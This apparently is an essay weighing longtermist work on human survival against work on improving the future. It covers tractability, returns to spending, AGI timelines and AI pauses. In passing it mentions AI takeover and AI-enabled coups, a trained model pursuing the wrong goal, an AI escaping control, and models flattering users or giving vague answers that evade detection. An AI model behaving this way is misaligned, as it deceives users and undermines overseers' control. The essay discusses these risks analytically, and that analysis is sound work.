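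David Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues most directly against trajectory-improving work. He says the likely sources of existential risk are fairly well known, and people have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. But the set of futures in which humanity survives is open-ended, and no single "control knob" sets their value. Predictions also get worse as systems become more complex and as centuries pass. He thinks it plausible that most interventions would do good in some of these futures and harm in others, and that nobody can tell which of those futures are more likely.

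Doubt about whether an intervention will help or harm can greatly reduce its expected value. If a reform has a 55% chance of raising F by some amount and a 45% chance of lowering it by the same amount, its expected effect is a tenth of what it would be if it were sure to help. At 51% to 49%, it is a fiftieth. Someone who assumed such a reform was sure to help could overestimate its value fiftyfold, even if they were right about the scale of the problem and right that the reform would last.

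Nick Laing answered Manheim by listing movements that set out to improve the future and succeeded, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, the ban on poison gas and the campaign for free HIV treatment. They worked by changing particular laws and norms in their own time. Laing is sceptical of any trajectory-improving work that doesn't also do this, and Manheim mostly agreed with him. The list is good evidence that people can tell better from worse over a century or two, at least on some questions, but weaker evidence about permanent effects, since slavery had also seemed permanent.

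Tyler John replied that people could build AI agents with well-understood, stable goals, and that such agents might become powerful enough to determine what happens everywhere they reach. Whoever chose those goals could then control the outcome after all. Manheim objected that building such agents is the aim of alignment research, which most people would class as survival work. He added that without much more progress, a powerful agent with a simple goal would almost certainly lead to a very bad outcome. So John's argument makes flourishing tractable only where developers have solved alignment. This weakens his argument less than it might seem, because F covers only futures in which civilisation survives. But much of what people could do to improve F still depends on survival work succeeding first.

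*Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (Buhler, 2025) argues that it is also unclear whether survival work makes the long-run future better or worse. Knowing that preventing extinction is good in the very long run requires weighing how aliens would use the same resources, how much suffering a surviving civilisation would create, and considerations nobody has thought of yet. Two experts who had read every argument could still disagree, because they would have only intuition to weigh these considerations against each other. Buhler suspects that evolution favoured intuitions that support survival and large populations, whether or not they are true.

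Critics replied that no research in evolutionary psychology shows that people inherit beliefs of this kind, and that many people feel no duty to create happy lives. Another objection was that rejecting every belief that rests on a judgement call would leave people unable to believe in the external world. But Buhler had asked only whether these particular judgements are reliable, which is a fair question. dan.pandori (2026) writes in *The Learning Trap* that a related debate, over whether people understand long-run consequences well enough to compare their options at all, has stalled, with people just trading intuitions.

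Buhler's doubt would favor survival work only if survival work were more clearly beneficial than trajectory-improving work. In Tremlett's thread, the user zdgroff argued that it is less clearly beneficial, because the value of the future given survival seems positive but not robustly so, whereas improving that future is good almost by definition, if anyone can do it. A vaccine stockpile, for example, will probably make extinction less likely, but the future it protects may not be good. The doubt about a given law on digital minds is whether it would help bring about a better future, which would certainly be worth having.

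### Agreement between rivals

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that the United States, China and Russia might find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should last. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace questions the common belief that such a survival agreement would be very hard to reach. She asks what the practical difficulty is, given that four of the people apparently caught in the arms race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

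But governments that all want to survive can still disagree about how likely a takeover is and who should slow down first, and the US president has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Trajectory-improving work doesn't always require rivals to agree on values, either. With an expiry clause, they only have to agree to put off a decision. But such clauses are hard to enforce. When asked whether space treaties were worth pursuing if a dominant power could ignore them, Moorhouse agreed that people shouldn't expect binding ones to hold. He thought the case for work on space rested on other policy tools, and he didn't want space governance to become the next big cause.

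### What the history of AI safety can show

MacAskill and Trammell were once very sceptical about AI safety. In the field's early days there was almost nowhere to work or donate apart from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Then research clarified which approaches were promising, machine learning advanced, and people founded organisations able to use money and staff, of which there are now dozens. Forethought expects work on flourishing to develop in a similar way, and MacAskill and Trammell give this precedent more weight than almost any other consideration.

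The precedent shows that a field can learn to absorb resources, but not how far those resources reduced the risk. Christiano's estimate of a high risk of takeover within three years doesn't suggest that the problem is close to being solved. There is also a selection effect, because people remember the speculative causes that grew and forget those that didn't.

AI safety researchers had to prepare for systems that didn't exist, and they did so by working on smaller versions of the problem. For example, they developed tools for studying the inner workings of current models, hoping the tools would also work on superintelligent ones. Forethought suggests doing the same for flourishing:

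- Work on how AI affects public reasoning today, before people rely on it for most of what they believe.
- Choose the values of current models well, as practice for choosing those of a superintelligence.
- Help to settle who may mine asteroids, since the answer could set a precedent for other star systems.

These projects would at least give a group of people relevant experience, but the small versions may not resemble the large ones. Who owns a tonne of platinum from an asteroid is mostly a commercial question, and a rule that settles it well could work badly for dividing galaxies.

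Forethought argues more generally that the expected tractability of an unexplored field can't be very low, because nobody knows enough to rule out success. If there is a 20% chance that doubling resources would solve 10% of the problem and an 80% chance that it would do nothing, the expected progress is still 2%, a fifth of what it would be if solving 10% were certain. Forethought also argues that better futures work covers many distinct areas. If five areas each had an independent 20% chance of being tractable, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was. The chance would be only 20% if the areas were either all tractable or all intractable, which they might be, since poor feedback and doubts about direction affect all of them.

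### Logarithmic returns

Another argument is that if returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem, there is a limit to how much less tractable flourishing can be. In Cotton-Barratt's version, the benefit is proportional to log(R) plus a constant, where R is the resources invested. He argues that this tends to hold, over a reasonable range, in areas with many disparate problems, such as a research field.

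The same curve can describe a single problem of unknown difficulty. If solving it will cost between $1 million and $1 trillion, and every doubling of spending within that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, then each of the about 20 doublings has a 5% chance of success, whether it adds $1 million or $100 billion.

Kwa treats a problem as ordinarily tractable if doubling the resources devoted to it solves 10% of it. The table shows what it would mean for a problem to be far from that baseline. The last row extends Kwa's reasoning by one step.

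| Share solved by each doubling | Tractability | Resources needed to solve 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 times the baseline | 1.07 times the present amount |
| 10% | Baseline | 2 times |
| 1% | One-tenth of the baseline | About 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | One-hundredth of the baseline | About 10³⁰ times |

Problems in the top row are rare, because someone has usually solved them already. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are at least as tractable as those in the third row. In 2022 he gave starting a Mars colony and proving the Riemann hypothesis as examples of very hard tasks, but humanity would have had a much better than 10% chance of doing either with a thousand times the resources it had then. Most problems therefore lie between the first and third rows, a hundredfold range in tractability.

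MacAskill and Trammell estimate that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival. The upper end of that estimate is hard to believe under logarithmic returns. If survival is at the baseline, a hundredfold gap puts flourishing in the last row, where progress is practically impossible. A hundredfold gap fits within Kwa's range only if doubling spending once would nearly eliminate the risk to survival, which few people who work on AI takeover would accept. A tenfold gap fits the model much better.

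But the model is mainly for reasoning about problems one knows little about. A commenter on Kwa's post observed that, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, nobody would have expected an increase in funding from $1 million to $2 million to do much towards vaccinating billions of people, whereas an increase from $100 billion to $200 billion might. Someone who knows that a task has a high minimum cost shouldn't expect the early doublings to achieve anything directly, though they may attract later money. Other tasks have linear returns. For example, each load of rubbish carted away from a pile costs about the same.

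Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a search through lines of inquiry that differ in promise by many orders of magnitude. If researchers can roughly tell which are best and follow those first, later work adds so little that total progress never exceeds a fixed limit.

A problem can be so neglected that there is nobody to fund. Another commenter on Kwa's post looked into paying for adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation working on it. When almost nobody works on a problem, the reason may be that others looked and found no way to make progress. Kwa makes an exception for problems with no plan of attack, such as teleportation. Trajectory-improving work doesn't fall under this exception, since drafting an expiry clause or testing a model for hidden loyalties is an ordinary task. Aiming directly at a near-best future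 comes closer to it, because we don't know what such a future looks like.

How tractable a problem seems also depends on how people define its size. A commenter suggested that problems seem similarly tractable partly because people describe them so that they are mostly unsolved but still small enough to make progress on. The problem of non-flourishing is instead defined by its distance from the best feasible future. Suppose that S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, and that a programme would raise F to 0.11, closing about 1.1% of the gap. If the best feasible future turns out to be ten times better than anyone thought, and everything else stays the same, F falls to 0.01 and the scale ratio rises from 36 to 396. The programme then closes only 0.1% of the gap, although its benefit compared with survival work hasn't changed.

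The scale ratio of 9,801, from the far end of Forethought's range, can't be combined with the assumption that tractability differs by a factor of at most 100. The ratio is that high when the best future is enormously valuable and the path to it is very narrow, and these same features make each percent of the problem harder to solve.

### How tractable survival work is

The tractability of work on survival is also uncertain, because nobody has measured how much each dollar spent reduces the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of AI's extinction risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years removes only about 3% of the risk. This can still be worth doing because the lives at stake are worth so much. Jones finds that spending nothing is right mainly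 when the risk is low and the available methods are ineffective.

In Jones's model, the first dollars bring roughly linear returns, so small budgets appear to achieve very little. Spending $300 million a year, about 0.001% of US GDP, would remove 0.0035% of the risk, and doubling that would remove another 0.0035%. Under Kwa's baseline, the same doubling would remove 10%, nearly 3,000 times as much. The shape of the returns curve therefore matters far more here than whether flourishing is 10 or 100 times less tractable.

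Preventing one catastrophe may also raise S by less than it seems, because a world that needed saving once is likely to need it again (a point made in a footnote to the *Supplement*). Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The average chance of surviving the next 70 years is then 59%. But someone who averts a catastrophe in the first year is 95% likely to be in the world with the 2% risk, so the chance of surviving the other 69 years is only 28%.

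Survival work includes alignment, whose tractability is also uncertain. Britain's AI Security Institute found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, where they matter most.

Manheim is still right that survival work offers clearer ways to make a difference. Alignment researchers can test a model, look for faults and try to correct them, which nobody working on the governance of distant galaxies can do. But these tests measure how present models behave, and the danger comes mainly from later ones.

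The same weakness affects work on flourishing, because MacAskill's hope of raising F through the character of AI systems also depends on training. If training can fail as it did with the model that learned to move right instead of reaching the coin, a system trained to care about ethics may not care about it when it advises a government or escapes control. Unreliable training makes both kinds of work harder, so it gives little reason to think either is more tractable.

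### Combining the three factors

MacAskill and Trammell's central estimates are that flourishing has 100 times the scale of survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. They think the last two approximately cancel, so the next dollar or hour should do about 100 times as much good if it goes to flourishing rather than survival. The stated conclusions sound weaker than that. Forethought concludes only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". MacAskill's introduction to the series goes a little further and calls flourishing a near-term priority, or maybe even *the* priority.

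The ranges are wide enough that either kind of work could be better. If neglectedness is at the bottom of its range and flourishing work is a hundredth as tractable as survival work, the two factors multiply to 0.1. With the lowest scale ratio, 1.9, survival work is then about five times better. At the other extreme, flourishing work is nearly 100,000 times better. But wide ranges alone don't justify treating the two as equal. Suppose the true ratio of flourishing work's value to survival work's follows a bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred on 100, with a two-thirds chance of lying between about 3 and 3,000. The chance that survival work is better is then only 9%.

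Averaging the ratio doesn't help, because which kind of work looks better depends only on the choice of unit. With the same curve, work on flourishing is worth about 39,000 on average if the value of survival work is fixed at 1, but survival work is worth about 4 on average if the value of work on flourishing is fixed at 1. To compare the two, a person would have to estimate the actual benefits of particular projects, which the three-factor method was supposed to make unnecessary.

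A better reason for caution is that surprising estimates are usually too extreme. Suppose someone starts out believing that two serious causes rarely differ by much more than a factor of ten. If they treat the calculation as a noisy measurement, with the spread just described, and combine it with that belief, the estimate falls from 100 to about 4, which puts the two causes within a factor of ten of each other. But this result depends heavily on the starting belief, which has no better support than the figures it is used to correct.

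The estimates may also leave out two discounts. If trajectory-improving work has only a one in ten chance of lasting and a 55% chance of pushing in the right direction, each probability cuts its value by a factor of ten, and together they remove the whole advantage. MacAskill and Trammell's tractability figure may already include some of this discount, and Buhler would apply part of it to survival work as well. But MacAskill and Trammell don't break the figure down, so readers can't tell how much of the discount it already includes.

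Diminishing returns best explain the modest conclusion. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the spending on a cause halves the good the next dollar does, so moving money from survival to flourishing would shrink the hundredfold advantage and eventually eliminate it. With a scale ratio of 100, the best split gives flourishing ten times survival's budget if it is a tenth as tractable, and an equal budget if it is a hundredth as tractable. "Same ballpark" fairly describes how total resources should eventually divide, even if the next dollar has a clear best use. At a scale ratio of 1.9, flourishing should get between 2% and 19% of what survival gets. It now gets between 1% and 10%, so even some people who expect survivors to do fairly well would have reason to want more spent on it.

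Reaching any of these splits would take time, because a field of about ten people can't use a sudden hundredfold increase in funding. MacAskill and Trammell think the most important work now is making the area more tractable through basic research and new organisations. For someone choosing a career, they give more weight to personal fit, and they expect many people to do more good in established work on AI takeover and pandemics. They suggest that others build up skills or savings until there is more for them to do.

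## Which work can wait

Saving money until a young field can use it is a small way of waiting. Someone who accepts the graded reading, and even MacAskill's low estimate of F, could go much further and leave nearly all trajectory-improving work to people who come later. Nobody can reverse extinction, but people who survive in a mediocre society can still improve it, and they will have AI systems that can do vastly more research than people can now. On this view, the job today is to get civilisation through the dangerous period and leave work on institutions and values to later generations.

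In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a sharper version of this argument, which concludes that only alignment needs work now. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over, and earlier work on space law or the rights of digital minds will have been wasted. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve those problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some kinds of work. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until then.

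Later AI labour can greatly reduce the value of early work. Suppose ten people spend five years studying how to divide up space, and AI systems later do 50,000 person-years of equally good work on the same question. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more year of work is inversely proportional to the total effort. Total effort rises from 50 person-years to 50,050, so the AI labour cuts the value of an extra year of early work by 99.9%.

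But F already includes whatever later people will do. Someone confident that survivors will fix their society should give a high F, and if F is above S, the SF model makes survival the larger problem without an argument about timing. A person who puts F at 0.1 expects most later efforts to fail or come too late, and can still defend waiting, but only by arguing that the same work on F would achieve more later than now.

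Waiting also depends on three things going right. Harmful lock-in, which is as hard to reverse as extinction, must not happen first. Later decision-makers must want to improve things, and later AI must be good at moral and strategic reasoning. A person who is 70% confident of each, and treats them as independent, should put the chance of all three at only about 34%.

### Would later people make the improvements?

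Even people who aren't sure the future will be good might still want civilisation to continue for now, because descendants who know more could choose to end it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that a world full of suffering would probably have rulers without the will or the control to stop. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people would today.

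Gloor, whom the essay also quotes, points out that if careful altruists who are willing to change course end up in charge, they will already have avoided most bad futures. Leaving the decision to later generations therefore helps mainly in the futures that need help least. He still thinks it makes preventing extinction a higher priority, quite a bit though not overwhelmingly, because later generations will know more. One commenter doubted that even thoughtful people would choose well, since many might support harsh retribution or risk enormous suffering for enormous benefits.

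Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, complained that the essay's title could mislead. Readers might take it as a case against keeping options open in general, when the essay disputes the claim that preventing extinction is enough to keep them open. Trajectory-improving work, such as adding an expiry clause to a space treaty, also keeps options open.

These objections mostly concern terrible futures and are weaker when applied to comfortable, mediocre ones. The citizens of the democratic alliance described earlier mean well and could change their charter, but they leave it alone because it suits them, so good intentions might not be enough.

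Suppose that S is 0.8, and that half of surviving worlds have leaders who would eventually raise the future's value to 0.5, while the other half have leaders who would lock in 0.01. F is then 0.255. In the worlds with good leaders, early work on institutions may add little, because the leaders would have done it anyway. But moving one percentage point of probability from bad leaders to good ones, among surviving worlds, adds about 0.0039 to the expected value of the future, while an extra point of S adds about 0.0026. Someone who counts on good leaders to improve the future later therefore has a strong reason to work now on who those leaders will be.

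### Opportunities that close early

Some dangers arise before superintelligence can help with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of a human using AI to seize power to come earlier than the risk of AI takeover, because seizing power is easier when the AI systems are helping people who already have some. If those people succeed, no one else can use a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because they will control it. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to repair it.

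Some dangers that arise late can only be prepared for early. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years with hardly any change. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed that up much. Politicians and chief executives also tend to hold their positions for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen well before then.

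Other deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race to superintelligence, China has a 20% chance, and the winner would control everything. If each country values resources by the square root of its share, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45 to China, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. For the United States, a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89, and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.8. Both should therefore want to agree in advance to an 80/20 split. Once one of them has won, it has nothing to gain by sharing. The deal would also have to be enforceable, and a country that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would gain nothing from it.

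AI researchers have a similar opportunity. They could form what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. Refusing gives them leverage only while employers need them, so that leverage weakens as AI takes over their work.

The two authors think some work can wait. They expect nanotechnology and technology for altering people's preferences to arrive late, and see limited value in preparing for either now beyond having a few people who understand them. For space, they suggest delaying the problem itself with a restriction like Ord's on travel beyond the solar system. This would give people time to use superintelligence to work out how to share the stars, but somebody has to negotiate the delay first.

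### Directing the later labour

Early work can also change what later AI labour does. In the example of dividing up space, 50 person-years of early research were almost worthless next to 50,000 from AI. But suppose the AI systems would do all that work in the year before countries had to decide. If the early researchers prepared data and well-defined questions, and this let the AI systems start one month sooner, the AI systems would do about 4,200 more person-years of work, which is more than 80 times what the researchers could have contributed directly.

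People must also be able and willing to use the help. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, officials working on sensitive matters in the United States and Britain couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff in advance. Building officials' trust in AI advice could also take time, so it helps to start early.

Developers also have to decide in advance how AI advisers should handle conflicting instructions. A model might be told to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the model be before it refuses? A superintelligence could help answer that question, but an earlier model may have carried out the order before anyone asks.

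### What survives a 90% haircut

Forethought accepts that waiting is sometimes right. In its *Supplement*, MacAskill and Trammell discuss problems that arise late, such as the governance of distant space. AI will do more of the work on these problems, and early work on them is more likely to turn out irrelevant and has consequences that are harder to predict. Summarizing the argument from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they say these effects often call for a major reduction in the estimated value of early work. But they think its expected value can still be very high even after a 90% reduction.

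By their own estimates, the next dollar could do 100, 36 or 1.9 times as much good on flourishing as on survival. A 90% haircut reduces those ratios to 10, 3.6 and 0.19, so the dollar should go to survival only in the last case. In general, if the starting ratio is R, early work on flourishing stays ahead as long as the haircut is smaller than 1 − 1/R, which is 99% for a ratio of 100 but only about 47% for a ratio of 1.9.

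The haircut could easily be larger than 90%. With logarithmic returns, a 90% haircut corresponds to a problem on which AI later does nine times as much work as people would have done without it. In the example with 50,000 person-years of AI labour, the haircut was 99.9%, which would reduce a ratio of 100 to 0.1. So even a very large scale doesn't justify early research that AI will repeat. The case is stronger for work that must happen before the AI labour arrives or that makes that labour more useful.

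MacAskill and Trammell's tractability estimate may already include this discount. If so, the ratio of 100 already reflects it, at least for flourishing work on average. But that average covers both preventing coups, which should get little or no discount, and governing galaxies, which should get a large one.

### If AGI comes soon

Expecting AGI soon weakens the case for working in any field that takes years to mature. If work on flourishing takes as long to develop as AI safety did, superintelligence may arrive before the field has achieved much. MacAskill and Trammell say that work in the most neglected areas of flourishing looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

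They wrote that in August 2025. A project that starts at the end of 2026 would need until the end of 2029 to run for three years, and forecasters disagree about whether it has that long. Christiano said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of takeover within three years. Ord thought AI that transforms society was likely a decade away, in an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Some of the gap is because the three are forecasting different events.

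A straight line between Alexander's first two dates gives about a one in three chance of AGI by the end of 2029. If a new field needs three years to achieve anything, his forecast reduces its expected value by only about a third. Someone who saw a 10% chance of having three years would reduce it by 90%.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares how much good people could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Reducing the risk of takeover is worth more the better the future would be without one, as in the two-term formula from *Beyond Existential Risk*.

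The estimated value of a future without takeover is the product of four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have power, and that those people reflect and bargain well.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
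| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both put 2035 highest. A very fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely, while a late one makes it more likely that China and other authoritarian states control much of the future. By Taylor's figures, a researcher working on takeover should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario. By MacAskill's, the threshold is 54%. Both think that well-informed people who can start immediately may meet that test, but that funders probably don't, because large sums take time to spend well.

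They tentatively conclude that trajectory-improving work has the most leverage when AGI is ten or more years away, because society is then more likely to avoid takeover and people will understand the problems better. But people who now have influence at the leading AI companies may lose it if governments or Chinese developers take the lead. The authors call several of the inputs illegible guesses and say that estimates made on another day could have put the 2027 scenario first. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* doubted that work on better futures has more leverage on long timelines, but was very uncertain.

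Even if MacAskill and Taylor are right, a person can't safely wait to see which timeline is correct. Some of the work that will matter in 2045 must start long before then. For example, a donor who wants thoughtful people in high office might back them for junior posts, which lead to senior ones a decade or two later. Survival work suited to short timelines can remain useful if AGI comes late, since it trains researchers who can move to other problems. According to Wiblin's summary of their conversation, Ord thinks such wide uncertainty calls for a balanced portfolio.

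### Pausing now or later

A pause in AI development would give both kinds of work more time. In the Effective Altruism Forum's April 2026 discussion of *Better Futures*, Dai asked Moorhouse why MacAskill wanted to pause only after AI reached human level. Dai thought MacAskill's low estimate of F, and his doubt that companies would build morally uncertain AI, were reasons to pause immediately. Many chances to improve the future come early in the transition, and hardly anyone is ready to use them.

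Dai suggested that researchers could study metaphilosophy, or how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it succeed. They could also try to persuade companies to build morally uncertain AI and look for ways to make it safer. Meanwhile, more people could learn about the case for better futures before development resumed.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, replied that a pause would plausibly be ten times as useful once AI could help significantly with these problems. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He thought a pause shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He held these views tentatively, and he supported efforts to bring a pause closer because one might well be necessary within two years.

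Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one could build the machinery for pausing and set a precedent for the next. It could also produce AI that was better aligned and more useful for the problems that matter most. Davidson agreed that this was possible but worried that people would be less willing to have a second pause if they saw nothing concrete come out of the first.

Their disagreement can be put in numbers. Let a pause now be worth 1 and a later one 10. If p is the chance of a later pause without one now, and p′ is the chance of a later pause after one now, then pausing now is better when

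1 + 10p′ > 10p.

Even if Davidson is right that a later pause is worth ten times as much as an early one, pausing now is better unless it lowers the chance of the later pause by more than ten percentage points. If a later pause is worth only twice as much, that threshold rises to 50 points. If an early pause makes a later one more likely, as Dai expects, it is better to have both.

There is little evidence on how one pause would affect the next. Commenters on *AI pause the case for ASAP* drew a comparison with Covid-19. One thought the pandemic had probably prepared people somewhat for a worse one, but MacAskill doubts this. The later pause may also be harder to achieve. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) accepts that international agreement on an immediate pause would be difficult, but expects agreement on a pause at human level to be even harder.

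The two sides also seem to have pauses of different lengths in mind. Davidson compares pausing to spending a limited stock of chips, which makes sense if political support would last only months or a few years. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, thinks that reducing some risks other than takeover to an acceptable level probably requires a long pause, perhaps several decades. For instance, protecting the welfare of AI systems may require a good understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for centuries. Two years of AI assistance matter much less to someone planning a pause that long.

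### Will AI be good at philosophy?

Davidson's tenfold figure depends on AI being able to help with philosophy and strategy. Dai has warned for several years that AI may be unusually bad at both. Training an AI system takes either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and both are scarce in these fields. If Dai is right, by the time of a late pause AI might be speeding up mathematics, weapons research and the manipulation of people much more than moral reflection.

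Mathematics is an example of how much feedback can help. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a computer can check many of these proofs line by line. Computers can't check philosophical arguments this way, which is why Moorhouse worried that AI systems might learn to tell people what they want to hear.

Davidson agreed that AI would probably speed up philosophy less than mathematics and coding. But he expected it to speed up philosophy more than science and technology, because philosophy doesn't have to wait for experiments. He also said that AI systems had been pretty good at philosophy and strategy so far. Dai has made the same point about experiments, and finds it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science. So they disagree more about the quality of fast AI philosophy than about its speed.

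Ord's view of current models partly supports Dai. In Wiblin's summary, Ord suggests that models have become better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove instead of more accurate. A checker would expose this vagueness in mathematics, but it could pass for wisdom in philosophy. Ord also said in July 2026 that models had not yet shown they could produce rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple connected units. The theorems AI has proved since then weaken that doubt for mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence about fields where nobody can confirm that a new idea is right.

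There is some evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that the model succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts. This is encouraging for questions that facts can settle, but facts of that kind can't settle whether a galaxy should contain bliss or achievement.

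Davidson could also reply that AI only has to reason better than the people who would otherwise decide, not as well as the best philosophers. A participant in another discussion with Dai thought that current models already reason better about philosophy than most of those people. Dai answered that different AI systems might tell different leaders different things. AI could even make human reasoning worse, by flattering people's bad ideas or producing convincing arguments for its own.

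More AI labour might not solve this. Dai describes a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies that grows exponentially. AI could extend the tree far beyond what anyone has time to read, while new technologies were making the answers urgent. People would then have to trust the AI's conclusions or judge for themselves from a small part of the tree.

Dai would therefore like many more philosophers to work on AI now, starting by explaining the unsolved problems to researchers, officials and the public. Dai could name only one professional philosopher, Amanda Askell, who works in alignment or closely with alignment researchers, and compared the situation to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. Learning to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad is trajectory-improving work that people can't leave to later AI, because they would need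 the answer to know whether to trust what the AI told them.
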